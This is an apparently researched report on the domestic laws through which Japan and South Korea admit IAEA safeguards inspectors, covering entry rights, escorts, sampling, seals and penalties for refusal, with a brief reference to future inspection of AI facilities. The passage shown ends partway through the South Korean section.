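# How Japan, South Korea and India Admit International Inspectors, and What This Means for AI Facilities

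## International inspection and the domestic law it needs

In an international inspection, a state lets outside officials examine sites on its territory so that other states can check whether it is keeping a treaty promise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, runs the most developed inspection system. Its inspectors use accounting, inspection and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force at the end of June 2025. Japan, South Korea and India all have one, on rather different terms.

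Governments sign these agreements, but the reactor, laboratory or workshop that inspectors want to see may belong to a company that is not a party to them. If the company's guard turns the inspectors away, the state may be in breach of its agreement with the IAEA. Whether the guard or the company has broken any law depends on that state's own statutes. A treaty that sent foreign inspectors into privately owned AI data centres would face the same difficulty.

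Every case therefore raises four questions: who may enter, which places they may enter, what they may do inside, and what happens if the occupier refuses. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the IAEA's three standard texts, which cover the first three questions at length. They contain much less on refusal, because agreements based on them bind only the state and the IAEA.

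### From declaration to yearly conclusion

Safeguards work much like a financial audit with a stocktake. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in a state, the state must run a national accounting system for that material. It divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones drawn so that all material entering, leaving and present can be measured. The state must send its first report to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. After that, it reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end and sends a full balance after every physical stocktake.

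The figure that matters most in these reports is "material unaccounted for", the gap between the books and the shelves:

material unaccounted for = (last physical inventory + increases − decreases) − new physical inventory

Suppose a plant counted 100 kilograms of plutonium at its last stocktake and has since received 40 and shipped 60. Its books show 80. If the new count finds 79.6, then 0.4 kilograms is unaccounted for. This gap is almost never zero at plants that handle powders and liquids, because every measurement carries some error. The IAEA must therefore state the figure together with its limits of accuracy, which help show whether measurement error could explain the gap.

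Inspectors test the numbers independently. They may examine records, make their own measurements, check the calibration of the plant's instruments and obtain duplicates of samples. Cameras and tamper-indicating seals cover the time between visits, though the IAEA may fix seals only where it and the state have agreed to them in the Subsidiary Arrangements. These are detailed implementing documents that the two negotiate, with an attachment for each facility. Some of this work is now done without an inspector present. In a June 2026 statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna described unattended instruments for a new fuel plant, which send their data remotely, and a laboratory that Japan and the IAEA run together at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant.

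The standard text for comprehensive agreements provides for ad hoc, routine and special inspections. Ad hoc inspections check the state's first report, later changes to it and international transfers. Routine inspections check the reports that follow, and inspectors may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance and to the records. The text also limits the amount of routine inspection. For a reactor the ceiling is one sixth of a man-year, or 50 inspector-days a year, since a man-year is defined as 300 days of one inspector's work. For a plant handling plutonium the ceiling is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater, but it is never below 450. A plant with 400 kilograms has a ceiling of 600. The IAEA must give 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5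 per cent, and a week's notice at reactors, but it may carry out a share of routine inspections unannounced.

To go beyond these limits, the IAEA may seek a special inspection if it considers the state's information, including the state's own explanations, inadequate. Under paragraph 77, however, it gets access to additional places "in agreement with the State", after consultation. If the state will not agree, the dispute goes to the Board or to arbitration, and in urgent cases the Board can call on the state to act at once.

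Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion for each state from all of this. The conclusions it may draw depend on the state's type of agreement.

### Comprehensive and item-specific agreements

Comprehensive agreements are based on INFCIRC/153 (Corrected), an IAEA information circular (INFCIRC) of 1972. Every state that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude such an agreement. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, regardless of who owns the material.

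Item-specific agreements follow an older text, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, of 1968. Safeguards apply only to items specifically placed under them and to nuclear material produced in or from those items. A supplier may have required safeguards as a condition of sale, the IAEA may have provided the item itself, or the state may have volunteered it. If a reactor then burns safeguarded fuel, the plutonium that forms in the fuel comes under safeguards too. For reactors, the permitted number of routine inspections rises with the quantity of material, from none for the smallest quantities to a right of access at all times above 60 "effective kilograms". This unit adjusts the weight of uranium for its enrichment.

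Some plants hold both safeguarded and unsafeguarded material. If a reprocessing plant is not itself under safeguards but receives safeguarded spent fuel, the state and the IAEA may agree to limit inspection to the fuel store until the fuel moves further into the plant. Safeguards at the store stop once it holds no safeguarded fuel. An inspector can therefore have the right to enter the store but not the room next to it, which has no real equivalent under a comprehensive agreement.

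The older text is stricter in one respect. A state with an item-specific agreement promises not to use the listed items for any military purpose. A state with a comprehensive agreement promises only not to use nuclear material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, and paragraph 14 lets it take material out of safeguards for other military uses, such as fuelling a submarine, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

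An item-specific agreement cannot support a judgement about the country as a whole. Three states, all outside the NPT, have such agreements. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's (JAEA) table of the IAEA's conclusions for 2024, the IAEA concluded that the material, facilities and other items under safeguards in those states had stayed in peaceful use, but it drew no conclusion about anything else there.

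### The Additional Protocol

Routine inspections under comprehensive agreements are good at detecting when a state removes material from a declared plant, but poor at finding plants the state never declared. Iraq's secret nuclear programme, discovered after the 1991 Gulf War, exposed this weakness. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board affirmed that inspectors must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. But according to the IAEA's 2016 guidance for states, the tools available under the existing agreements were limited. In May 1997 the Board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, published as INFCIRC/540 (Corrected).

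Article 2 widens what a state must declare, well beyond nuclear material. The list takes in:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls it (Article 2.a.(i));
- every building on a nuclear site, with its use and a map (2.a.(iii));
- certain manufacturing, such as the making of centrifuge parts (2.a.(iv));
- uranium mines (2.a.(v));
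- exports of listed equipment (2.a.(ix));
- plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years (2.a.(x)).

Most of this is due within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, with updates by 15 May each year. Under Article 2.b, the state promises only to "make every reasonable effort" to supply information about private research on enrichment or reprocessing done without government money or control. A government cannot easily declare research it does not know about, and domestic law again determines whether it can require a private laboratory to report its work.

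Inspectors may then visit locations in person, which is called complementary access. Article 4 forbids the IAEA to use this access "mechanistically or systematically" to check every line of the declaration. At nuclear sites, mines and similar declared places, the IAEA may visit selected locations to assure itself that there is no undeclared activity. Elsewhere, it may request access only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it, and it must normally let the state explain first. It must request access in writing, with reasons, at least 24 hours ahead. If inspectors are already at a site for another purpose, they need to give only two hours' notice to see any other place on it, or less in exceptional circumstances.

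The duty to admit inspectors is stricter for some places than for others. Article 5.a makes no exception for any place on a nuclear site. If a state is "unable" to provide access to a workshop or laboratory that it declared elsewhere, it must try without delay to satisfy the IAEA by other means (Article 5.b). The widest category is any other location that the IAEA specifies, where a state that cannot provide access may use adjacent locations or other means (Article 5.c). The duty is thus weaker roughly where inspectors move from licensed nuclear premises to ordinary private ones, plausibly because governments did not want to promise entry to buildings over which their own constitutions give them limited power.

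What inspectors may do also varies by location. On a nuclear site they may look around, measure radiation, apply seals and take environmental samples (Article 6.a). These samples include wipes of dust from a surface, in which a laboratory can find minute traces of uranium or plutonium. At an undeclared location under Article 5.c, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples. They may use visual observation and radiation detectors there only if the results do not resolve the IAEA's question. Article 9 provides for sampling over a wide area, but the IAEA may not ask for this until its Board has approved the technique and the procedures.

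Owners worry about what else an inspector will see, and Article 7 addresses this by providing for managed access. If the state requests it, the IAEA and the state arrange the visit to protect commercially sensitive information, keep proliferation-sensitive knowledge from spreading, or meet safety and security rules. They might cover a machine or fix the route through a building. The arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is needed to give "credible assurance" that the location contains no undeclared material or activity. Only the state can request managed access. A company that wants its process hidden has to persuade its government to ask, and the Protocol doesn't oblige the government to agree.

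### The inspectors and their status

A state can refuse any inspector the IAEA proposes. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Director General proposes an official, giving their name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, it can expect the Director General to refer the matter to the Board. The Protocol makes acceptance the default. Under Article 11, the IAEA notifies the state that the Board has approved an inspector, and the designation stands unless the state objects within three months.

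States could once easily delay inspectors through visas, because the older wording called for issuing them "as quickly as possible" without setting a deadline. Article 12 of the Protocol calls for multiple-entry visas, issued within one month and valid for at least a year, which matters a great deal when the notice period for an inspection is 24 hours.

Inspectors' immunities come from a separate treaty, the Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the IAEA, and states outside it must still grant inspectors enough protection to do their work. The main protection is immunity from legal process for what officials say, write and do in their official capacity, so a site owner who sues an inspector for trespass or a broken instrument will normally fail. The state and the IAEA settle claims over damage from inspections between themselves under international law, except for damage from nuclear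 accidents, and the owner is not a party to the settlement. In return, inspectors may not operate the facility or direct its staff to carry out any operation, though they may use their own measuring and surveillance equipment, and the IAEA must protect any commercial secrets they learn.

Paragraph 89 of INFCIRC/153 and Article 4.f of the Protocol allow a state to send its own representatives with the inspectors, provided that they do not delay or impede the inspectors. The state need not use this right. But if a national statute bars foreign inspectors from entering without an escort, the government has to have an official ready within the notice period, or its own law will put it in breach of its safeguards obligations.

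### The broader conclusion

With a comprehensive agreement alone, the IAEA can normally conclude only that the nuclear material a state declared remained in peaceful activities. If the Protocol is also in force, and the IAEA finds no indication that declared material was diverted or that there is undeclared nuclear material or activity anywhere in the state, it draws the broader conclusion that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Because this conclusion rests on an absence of indications, its worth depends on how thoroughly the IAEA was able to look.

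The IAEA does not automatically draw the broader conclusion that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, even when the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states in its report on 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 with both agreements in force. Japan has received it every year since 2004, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna.

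### When the occupier refuses

None of the three standard texts gives the IAEA any remedy against a site owner. If the IAEA cannot verify that a state has diverted nothing, its Board may report the matter to the member states and the United Nations, which puts pressure on the government but does not give inspectors access to the site.

Domestic law has to give inspectors a right of entry and oblige people to let them work, and the IAEA's *Handbook on Nuclear Law* (2010) offers model clauses for this. One clause gives designated IAEA inspectors access to any location that the safeguards agreement and its protocols provide for. Others oblige licence holders, and anyone "performing activities subject to the safeguards agreement", to let the inspectors work. But the owner of an ordinary warehouse that the IAEA selects for sampling holds no nuclear licence and may carry on no nuclear activity,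 so this express duty may not apply to them. The model chapter on safeguards also contains no penalty, though the handbook lists enforcement among the things a law needs and allows it to appear elsewhere in the statute. A parliament that copied only the safeguards chapter would create a right of entry with no stated consequence for blocking it.

According to IAEA guidance, the Protocol covers places the nuclear regulator does not usually oversee. An education ministry may oversee the relevant university research, for example, and a natural resources ministry the mines. The safeguards authority therefore needs legally enforceable channels to the other ministries. The United States dealt with private owners directly in its statute on the Protocol, which Counsel Stack reproduces. Under the statute, the government must give written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of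 a location before complementary access may take place there.

Domestic law can also work against inspection. According to the United States' *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's Board, Iran adopted legislation that put conditions on its cooperation with the agency. The IAEA (2026) reported that Iran went further in February 2026, telling the agency that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The European Union holds that Iran cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances. Under the general rule of treaty law, a state may not use its own statutes to excuse breaking a treaty. Iran therefore cannot rely on its legislation, but the rule does not settle its argument from armed attack. The legal case against Iran has not secured access for inspectors, and for 2025 the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared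 at several Iranian facilities.

Article 98 of Japan's constitution requires faithful observance of treaties, and the prevailing reading is that a treaty has the force of law once promulgated and ranks above ordinary statutes. Article 6 of South Korea's constitution gives a duly concluded and promulgated treaty the same effect as domestic law. In India, a treaty does not alter private rights until Parliament legislates, which Article 253 empowers it to do. Even in Japan and South Korea, a safeguards agreement is a poor basis for ordering a plant manager to admit inspectors, because its duties fall on the state and it sets no penalty for a manager who refuses. Both countries therefore provide for the inspectors in their nuclear statutes.

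## Japan's nuclear law and the inspectors it admits

Japan's nuclear statute is Act No. 166 of 1957, known as the Reactor Regulation Act. Most of it concerns licensing and safety. The main provisions for foreign inspectors are Chapter XII, which regulates internationally controlled material, and Article 68, which covers entry to premises. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent regulator set up after the 2011 Fukushima accident, enforces both.

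The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material* (1957), includes amendments up to Act No. 44 of 2023. That amendment's changes concern ageing reactors and took effect on 6 June 2025. Masui (2025) explains in *GX脱炭素電源法の一部の施行にあたって* that operators of reactors more than 30 years old now need the NRA's approval for a long-term management plan at least every ten years.

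Japan's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force on 2 December 1977 and its Additional Protocol on 16 December 1999, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a non-profit foundation that carries out most of Japan's own safeguards inspections. The Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the Act in 1977 and 1999 to match. Japan was the first country with an extensive nuclear programme to accept the Protocol. In Article 68, paragraph 7 implements the safeguards agreement and paragraph 8 implements the Protocol.

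### Permission, records and notification

Inspectors compare records with material, so the law must require someone to keep records. The Act imposes this duty for internationally controlled material, which Article 2(12) defines as nuclear material, reactors and other equipment subject to safeguards or other controls under Japan's agreements with the IAEA or a foreign government. The NRA publishes notices of what falls under the definition, so it can update the list when the agreements change, without a new statute.

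Agreements with foreign governments apply to nuclear material in Japan because states that sell such material usually attach conditions to its later use. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the agreement with the United States covered 150,101 of the 212,923 kilograms of plutonium in Japan at the end of 2025. The same kilogram may fall under several agreements at once.

Under Article 61-3, anyone who wants to use internationally controlled material needs the NRA's permission. The application must state the purpose and method of use, the type and amount of material, the place and the expected period. Reactor operators and others who already hold a licence under another chapter do not need separate permission, but they must tell the NRA the type and amount in advance. Using the material without permission carries a fine of up to 3 million yen.

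Users must then keep records at the site (Article 61-7) and write "accounting provisions", a set of internal rules for measuring and controlling the material (Article 61-8). The NRA must approve these rules before users start, and it can order changes. Both the company and its employees must follow the rules. If a user breaks them, the NRA may withdraw the permission or suspend it for up to a year.

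In 2025 these duties applied at 2,177 facilities and other locations, of which 1,877 were small users outside the nuclear industry, such as a laboratory with a jar of uranium salt. A small user may hold at most 300 grams of natural or depleted uranium and 900 grams of thorium under its licence, and reports twice a year. All users sent the NRA a total of 4,958 accounting reports that year. The NRA forwards the reports the IAEA needs through the Foreign Ministry.

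A workshop that makes centrifuge parts can matter to the IAEA even if it holds no uranium. Article 61-9-4 covers such places through "international specified activities", which the Act defines as the activities listed in Annex I of the Additional Protocol. These include manufacturing centrifuge rotor tubes, nuclear-grade graphite and other specialised goods. Anyone who carries out such an activity without using internationally controlled material must notify the NRA of its type, scale, place and expected duration within 30 days of starting, and of any later changes within 30 days. They do not need permission, so the NRA may first learn of a centrifuge workshop a month after it opens. That is early enough for the Protocol, under which states update their declarations once a year.

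The NRA can also demand information from people who have no standing duty to report. Under Article 67(5), it may require users "or other persons" to report on matters the IAEA has raised, to the extent that Japan needs the information to report or explain something under the Protocol. Failing to report, or reporting falsely, carries a fine of up to 1 million yen. This power goes further than the "every reasonable effort" the Protocol requires of a state regarding private research, although the NRA has to know whom to ask.

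### Japan's own inspections

Article 61-8-2 requires users to undergo periodic national safeguards inspections by the NRA. NRA staff may enter offices, factories and other workplaces, examine books and other articles, obtain samples, and fix seals or monitoring devices. They must carry an identity card and show it on request, and they may not use these powers for a criminal investigation.

Japan inspects its own operators because its government is responsible to the IAEA for the accuracy of its reports. The Japanese inspectors do essentially the same work as the IAEA's, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center, and often do it on the same visit. They audit the books, count items, measure material and take samples.

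The NRA's own staff do only a small part of the inspection work. Article 61-23-2 allows the NRA to designate a private body for it, and the NRA has designated the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), which has about 170 staff and began inspecting in January 2000. For each inspection, the NRA issues written instructions with the date, time and place, the objects to check and the positions of any seals. The inspector must tell the NRA immediately about anything the instructions do not cover. The NMCC describes its share as standardised inspections that leave no room for discretion.

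Several other provisions compensate for giving private employees a public power of entry. The NRA must approve each inspector's appointment and can order an inspector's dismissal. The inspectors count as public officials under criminal law, so the rules on official bribery apply to them. An operator who objects to a decision can ask the NRA to review it.

In 2025 the national inspections took 1,954 person-days (one person-day is one inspector's work for one day), of which the NMCC supplied 1,810. Three reprocessing facilities took 717 of them, more than a third of the total, while 55 power reactor facilities took 183. Fuel at a power station comes in assemblies that an inspector can count, whereas a reprocessing plant handles plutonium in solutions and powders.

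Since 2020 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has also inspected small users of nuclear material without the IAEA. The NRA's *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026) records that it spent 22 person-days inspecting 13 such places in 2025 and passed the results to the IAEA.

### Who may enter under Article 68

Article 68 gives both foreign inspectors and Japanese officials the right to enter nuclear sites. Three of its paragraphs matter most here.

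| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 7 | Paragraph 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | NRA staff | Persons designated by the IAEA or by a state that supplied controlled material | Persons designated by the IAEA |
| Where | Users' premises or any other place | Users' premises | Users' premises or any other place the IAEA designates |
| Escort | None | NRA official or NMCC inspector | NRA official, and in some cases a Foreign Ministry official |
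| Must people answer questions? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit | What Japan needs to give the IAEA an explanation or to secure a paragraph 8 visit | The scope of the international agreements | The scope of the Additional Protocol |

Paragraph 7 covers routine inspections and the other visits that the safeguards agreement provides for. It also admits officials of a foreign government, a case the IAEA's standard texts do not address. If Japan's agreement with a supplier state provides for that state's own inspectors, they can enter a Japanese plant without a further statute. A company that uses foreign nuclear material may therefore have to admit inspectors from a foreign state as well as from the IAEA.

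Both paragraphs define the inspectors' powers by reference to a treaty. Article 68 admits the inspector "within the scope" of the agreement or the Protocol, without listing the strategic points at a reactor or the steps of a complementary access visit. This avoids the risk that a gap in such a list would allow the IAEA less than the treaty does. However, site owners have to read the Protocol to learn what an inspector may do in their building. An owner who refuses something beyond that scope has presumably committed no offence, but few owners would be confident enough in their reading of it to refuse.

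Where a paragraph 8 visit can take place depends on the phrase "any other place designated by the International Atomic Energy Agency" in the official translation. Japanese Law Translation's *核原料物質、核燃料物質及び原子炉の規制に関する法律* (1957) prints the Japanese text alongside the English. In the Japanese, "other place" (その他の場所) ends a list that opens with the premises of users of controlled material. Read strictly, the grammar would allow an owner to argue that the "other place" must belong to a user too. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would exclude the workshops that notify the NRA under Article 61-9-4. Those workshops notify because they use no controlled material. The Protocol provides for access to them, and the Diet needed paragraph 8 to cover them.

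The English translation of Article 68 also understates the inspectors' power to take samples. It uses "request the submission of", but the Japanese verb, 収去する, means to take something away. IAEA inspectors may therefore remove a sample themselves, limited to the minimum amount necessary for testing.

### Why paragraph 8 leaves out questions

In the original Japanese, paragraphs 7 and 8 give foreign inspectors the same list of powers, except that only paragraph 7 allows them to "question the persons concerned" (関係者に質問し).

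This is probably deliberate, because the penalties in Article 80 make the same distinction. It is an offence to give no answer or a false one during a visit under paragraph 4 or 7, but for visits under paragraph 8 the offence covers only refusing, obstructing or evading entry, inspection or sampling.

The Act gives no reason, but the treaties suggest one. The IAEA's Statute provides for access to people whose occupation involves safeguarded material or facilities. That description fits the staff of a nuclear plant, whom paragraph 7 covers, but not the owner of an ordinary workshop. Japan seems to have compelled answers only from people who had chosen to work with controlled material. The Protocol's list of what inspectors may do during complementary access also omits interviews, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the standard comprehensive agreement does not list them either.

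An IAEA inspector on a paragraph 8 visit may still ask questions, and most owners will probably answer. If an owner stays silent, the IAEA can get an answer through the NRA official, who can ask the same question under paragraph 4. Silence is then an offence.

### Escorts and national staff

The agreements allow a state to send an escort with the inspectors, but Article 68 requires one. Foreign inspectors may enter only "under the attendance of" a Japanese official or, under paragraph 7, an NMCC inspector. If no escort comes, the IAEA has no right of entry under the statute, and an owner who refuses entry has probably not violated it.

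An NRA official must escort the IAEA inspectors on a paragraph 8 visit. NMCC inspectors cannot do this, even though the NMCC supplies more than nine tenths of the person-days for national inspections. This is probably because complementary access requires decisions on the spot, such as which machines to cover, and the NMCC's mandate excludes discretion. The rule can cause difficulty when notice is short. If IAEA inspectors are at a plant with an NMCC inspector and give two hours' notice that they want to see another building on the site, an NRA official has to be there or close by.

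A Cabinet Order sets out when an official designated by the Minister for Foreign Affairs must also attend. The Foreign Ministry handles Japan's communications with the IAEA, so it has an interest in visits that could lead to a diplomatic dispute.

Paragraph 4 gives NRA staff their own power to enter "any other places" to gather what Japan needs for an explanation to the IAEA, or to make sure that a paragraph 8 visit can go ahead. They can go before the IAEA does, which is useful because the Protocol normally gives the state a chance to resolve a question before inspectors come. They can also accompany the inspectors, and they have wider powers than the inspectors do. The drawback for the IAEA is that an earlier national visit also warns the owner. The Act does not require the NRA to go first, and the IAEA would presumably prefer that the NRA not do so if it suspects concealment.

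Article 68 contains few safeguards for the owner. It does not require advance notice to the owner, set visiting hours or exempt any kind of building. By contrast, when NRA staff survey land for a nuclear waste burial area, Article 51-33 of the same Act requires them to notify the owner and allow written comments, and bars them from fenced or residential land between sunset and sunrise. The Diet could hardly have given owners time for written comments under paragraph 8, because the IAEA has to give only 24 hours' notice. But a duty to notify the owner, which the United States included in its statute on the Protocol, would have fit within that deadline.

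Some procedures are set in rules and guidelines rather than in the statute, and these can be changed without the Diet's approval. In July 2024, after a public consultation that drew 20 comments, the Nuclear Regulation Authority put forward a complete rewrite of its rules on internationally controlled material and its guidelines for safeguards entry and inspection (*国際規制物資の使用等に関する規則等の改正案に対する意見公募の結果及び改正案の決定*, 2024).

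### Seals and devices

Paragraphs 10 to 13 of Article 68 authorise seals and devices such as cameras separately from entry, because they stay in place after the inspectors leave and so intrude for longer than a visit. Under the safeguards agreement, NRA staff (paragraph 10) and the IAEA (paragraph 12) may fix them at the premises of people using controlled material, to monitor the movement of that material. Under the Protocol, paragraphs 11 and 13 extend this to "any other place" and to things other than controlled material. The official translation uses "other substances", but the Japanese word, 物, also covers objects. The IAEA could therefore seal a machine or a cabinet under paragraph 13, if the Protocol allows a seal at that location.

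The escort rules for sealing are the same as for entry. An NMCC inspector may attend when the IAEA fixes a seal under the safeguards agreement, but under the Protocol only an NRA official may attend, joined where necessary by a Foreign Ministry official.

Paragraph 14 forbids anyone to remove or damage a seal or device without legitimate grounds. The ban applies even to cleaners and contractors who know nothing about the IAEA. The exception would presumably cover a firefighter who has to break a sealed door.

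### What refusal costs

Refusing, obstructing or evading an IAEA inspection carries a fine of up to 1 million yen under Article 80, whether the inspectors come under paragraph 7 or paragraph 8. Breaking a seal carries the same maximum fine. If an employee turns inspectors away, Article 81 allows a court to fine the company up to 1 million yen as well as fining the employee.

These are small sums for a nuclear company, and low by the Act's own standards. A person who refuses an NRA safety inspection under Article 61-2-2 faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 million yen, or both. A power company can be fined up to 100 million yen, a hundred times the maximum for refusing an IAEA inspector.

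For users who hold a permission, losing it is a more serious threat than a fine. Under Articles 61-4 and 61-6, the NRA may withdraw a user's permission, or suspend it for up to a year, if a court has fined that user for breaking the Act. Refiners and users of nuclear fuel face an equivalent rule. A fine of 1 million yen can therefore lead to the closure of the business. This threat doesn't work on people without a permission, and paragraph 8 exists partly to reach them.

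The Act relies on the owner's fear of punishment to secure entry, as Article 68 does not authorise anyone to enter by force. If an owner refuses, a prosecution may punish the refusal months later, but by then anything the IAEA wanted to see could be gone. Under paragraph 6, the Japanese officials' powers are not for criminal investigation, which bears on the warrant rules in Japan's constitution.

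Article 76 applies the Act to the Japanese state, except for the chapter on penalties, so a ministry that runs a laboratory must admit the inspectors but cannot be fined for turning them away. If it does turn them away, the IAEA's remedy is to complain to the government under the treaty.

### Japan's record

Japan receives more IAEA inspections than any other country. They account for over 20 per cent of the person-days the IAEA spends on inspection worldwide, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA)'s *保障措置実施に係る事業者連絡会* (2026). The NRA expects the load to grow as the reprocessing plant and the new fuel plant at Rokkasho near completion. It made its safeguards office a full division in July 2025 and added seven inspector posts over two financial years.

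Complementary access under the Protocol is a small part of this work. The NRA counted 25 such visits in 2025, the same as in 2024, and they took its staff 40 person-days. It also took part in 89 visits to check that plants matched the designs Japan had given the IAEA. These figures leave out the Foreign Ministry's activities, so they may understate the total. Even so, the power to enter "any other place" has not led to many visits, which fits the Protocol's ban on using complementary access mechanically or systematically.

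The IAEA concluded in its statement for 2025, published in June 2026, that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful activities. It has reached this conclusion for every year since 2003 (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026). The Japanese mission in Vienna counts from 2004 because the IAEA publishes each conclusion the following year.

Inspectors reached this conclusion without counting everything. Normal safeguards remain difficult to apply at units 1 to 3 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the fuel melted in 2011. Cameras and radiation monitors cover the buildings continuously, and the IAEA and the NRA apply extra site-specific measures. Together these can show that nobody has removed material without declaring it, but not how much material is there.

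The legal framework is under review. The NRA has been running a study group on the national safeguards system since October 2025. The IAEA is separately revising its 2016 overall plan for inspecting Japan and told Japanese officials in March 2025 that it expected only minor differences, as the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) reported to operators.

### A workshop with no nuclear material

Suppose a small private company machines metal tubes for aircraft makers. It holds no uranium and has never notified the NRA of anything. The IAEA finds a trade record suggesting that some of the tubes would suit gas centrifuges, and nothing in Japan's declaration explains the record.

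Most of the Act does not apply to this company because it uses no internationally controlled material. It needs no permission, keeps no accounts for the NRA and undergoes no safeguards inspections. Paragraph 7 of Article 68 does not apply to it either, so the IAEA has to rely on the Protocol and paragraph 8 for access.

The IAEA would normally start by asking Japan to explain the record. The NRA could then require the company to report on its tubes and customers under Article 67(5), and send staff to look at the workshop and question the owner under paragraph 4. If the tubes are aircraft parts with the wrong dimensions for a centrifuge, the matter may end there.

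The IAEA can request access at a day's notice if the answer does not satisfy it. The inspectors arrive with an NRA official and perhaps someone from the Foreign Ministry. In a place that Japan has not declared, the Protocol at first allows them only to take environmental samples, although paragraph 8 mentions books, documents and other articles. They therefore wipe dust from the machines and leave. If the samples do not settle the question, they can return to look around and use radiation detectors.

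The owner may worry more about the aircraft makers' designs than about uranium. Managed access would let the company cover a drawing or a half-finished part, but Article 68 gives the owner no right to make the government request managed access. The confidentiality rule in Article 68-2 protects secrets about the physical security of nuclear material, but not a machinist's trade secrets. The owner has to rely on the IAEA's duty of confidentiality and on whatever other Japanese law binds the escorts.

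If the company really does make centrifuge rotor tubes, it should have notified the NRA under Article 61-9-4, and Japan should have declared it. NRA staff could inspect it under the ordinary power in paragraph 1, and IAEA inspectors could look around and examine the relevant production and shipping records on their first visit. Failing to notify is itself an offence, punishable by a fine of up to 1 million yen.

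In either case the owner might still refuse. A court could fine the owner and the company at most 1 million yen each for turning the IAEA away, and the company has no nuclear permission to lose. If an aircraft contract is worth many times that, the fine alone may not persuade the owner to let the inspectors in. The NRA could try to enter under paragraph 4, but a second refusal would bring only another fine of the same size. Japan would then have to satisfy the IAEA in some other way, such as by arranging for samples from a neighbouring property.

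## South Korea's nuclear law and the inspectors it admits

South Korea admits foreign inspectors under a single provision, Article 98 of the Nuclear Safety Act. The national regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, enforces the Act and entrusts much of the technical safeguards work to the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC), a public institute in Daejeon. The country runs 26 power reactors but has no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant, so it lacks the kind of site that takes up the most inspection time in Japan. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement dates from 1975, and its Additional Protocol entered into force in February 2004.

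The Korean Law Information Center's English translation of the Act, *Nuclear Safety Act* (2020), has no legal force and includes amendments up to Act No. 17755 of December 2020. It marks amended provisions with the dates of the changes. Article 98 has no such mark, so its wording apparently dates from the Act's adoption in July 2011.

Another amendment came in May 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *SMR Development to Accelerate"... What Is in the Amended Nuclear Safety Act?* (2026), it lets developers of new reactors request an early design review, requires users of nuclear fuel material to appoint a safety manager, and divides administrative fines into five tiers. Article 98 is not among the changes listed. From January 2027 the Commission may excuse users with excellent safety management from that year's regular inspection, but this applies only to South Korea's own inspections,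 not the IAEA's.

### What the Commission may demand

Article 98(1) lets the Commission order people to report on their business or submit documents. The power covers nuclear operators, firms that read radiation dosimeters, companies that help build or run reactors, and anyone who handles internationally controlled material "or is engaged in the relevant research". Article 2(17) defines this material by reference to South Korea's treaties and leaves the list to an Ordinance of the Prime Minister. The government can therefore extend the list without the National Assembly's approval.

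Paragraph 2 lets the Commission's officials enter places of business, factories, ships, research facilities and other sites. They may enter to check a report, to carry out inspections under the Act, or when the safety of a nuclear facility especially requires it. They may examine books and equipment, question people and take the minimum samples needed for testing.

If such an inspection reveals something contrary to the Act "or international commitments", paragraph 3 allows the Commission to order a correction. Disobeying the order is an offence, so a private company can be punished over what began as a treaty obligation of the state. But the order must be based on the Commission's own inspection, so if the IAEA finds the problem, Korean officials must carry out their own inspection before they can use paragraph 3.

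### The foreign inspectors

Paragraph 4 admits people designated by the IAEA or by the government of a country that supplied internationally controlled material. They may examine books, documents and facilities, question people and take samples, much as Korean officials do under paragraph 2. Like Japan's Article 68, it defines their powers by reference to treaties, with the words "within the scope determined by international commitments".

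South Korea's law covers the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in one paragraph, so the power to question people, as written, extends to complementary access under the Protocol. Japan's law has a separate paragraph for each, and only the one on the safeguards agreement lets inspectors question people. An owner in South Korea could still object that questions fall outside the "scope" of the commitment because the Protocol's list of permitted activities doesn't include interviews. The Korean text doesn't rule out that argument, which the Japanese text settles in the owner's favour.

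Foreign inspectors must work under the supervision of officials "belonging to and designated by the Commission". KINAC's employees do not belong to the Commission. Article 121 treats them as public officials when they do entrusted work, but only for criminal penalties. Article 111 sets out what the Commission may entrust to KINAC and other bodies. It does not mention supervising foreign inspectors, but it allows a Presidential Decree to add other tasks. Unless a decree adds this task, a Commission official has to attend, even when the IAEA gives only two hours' notice.

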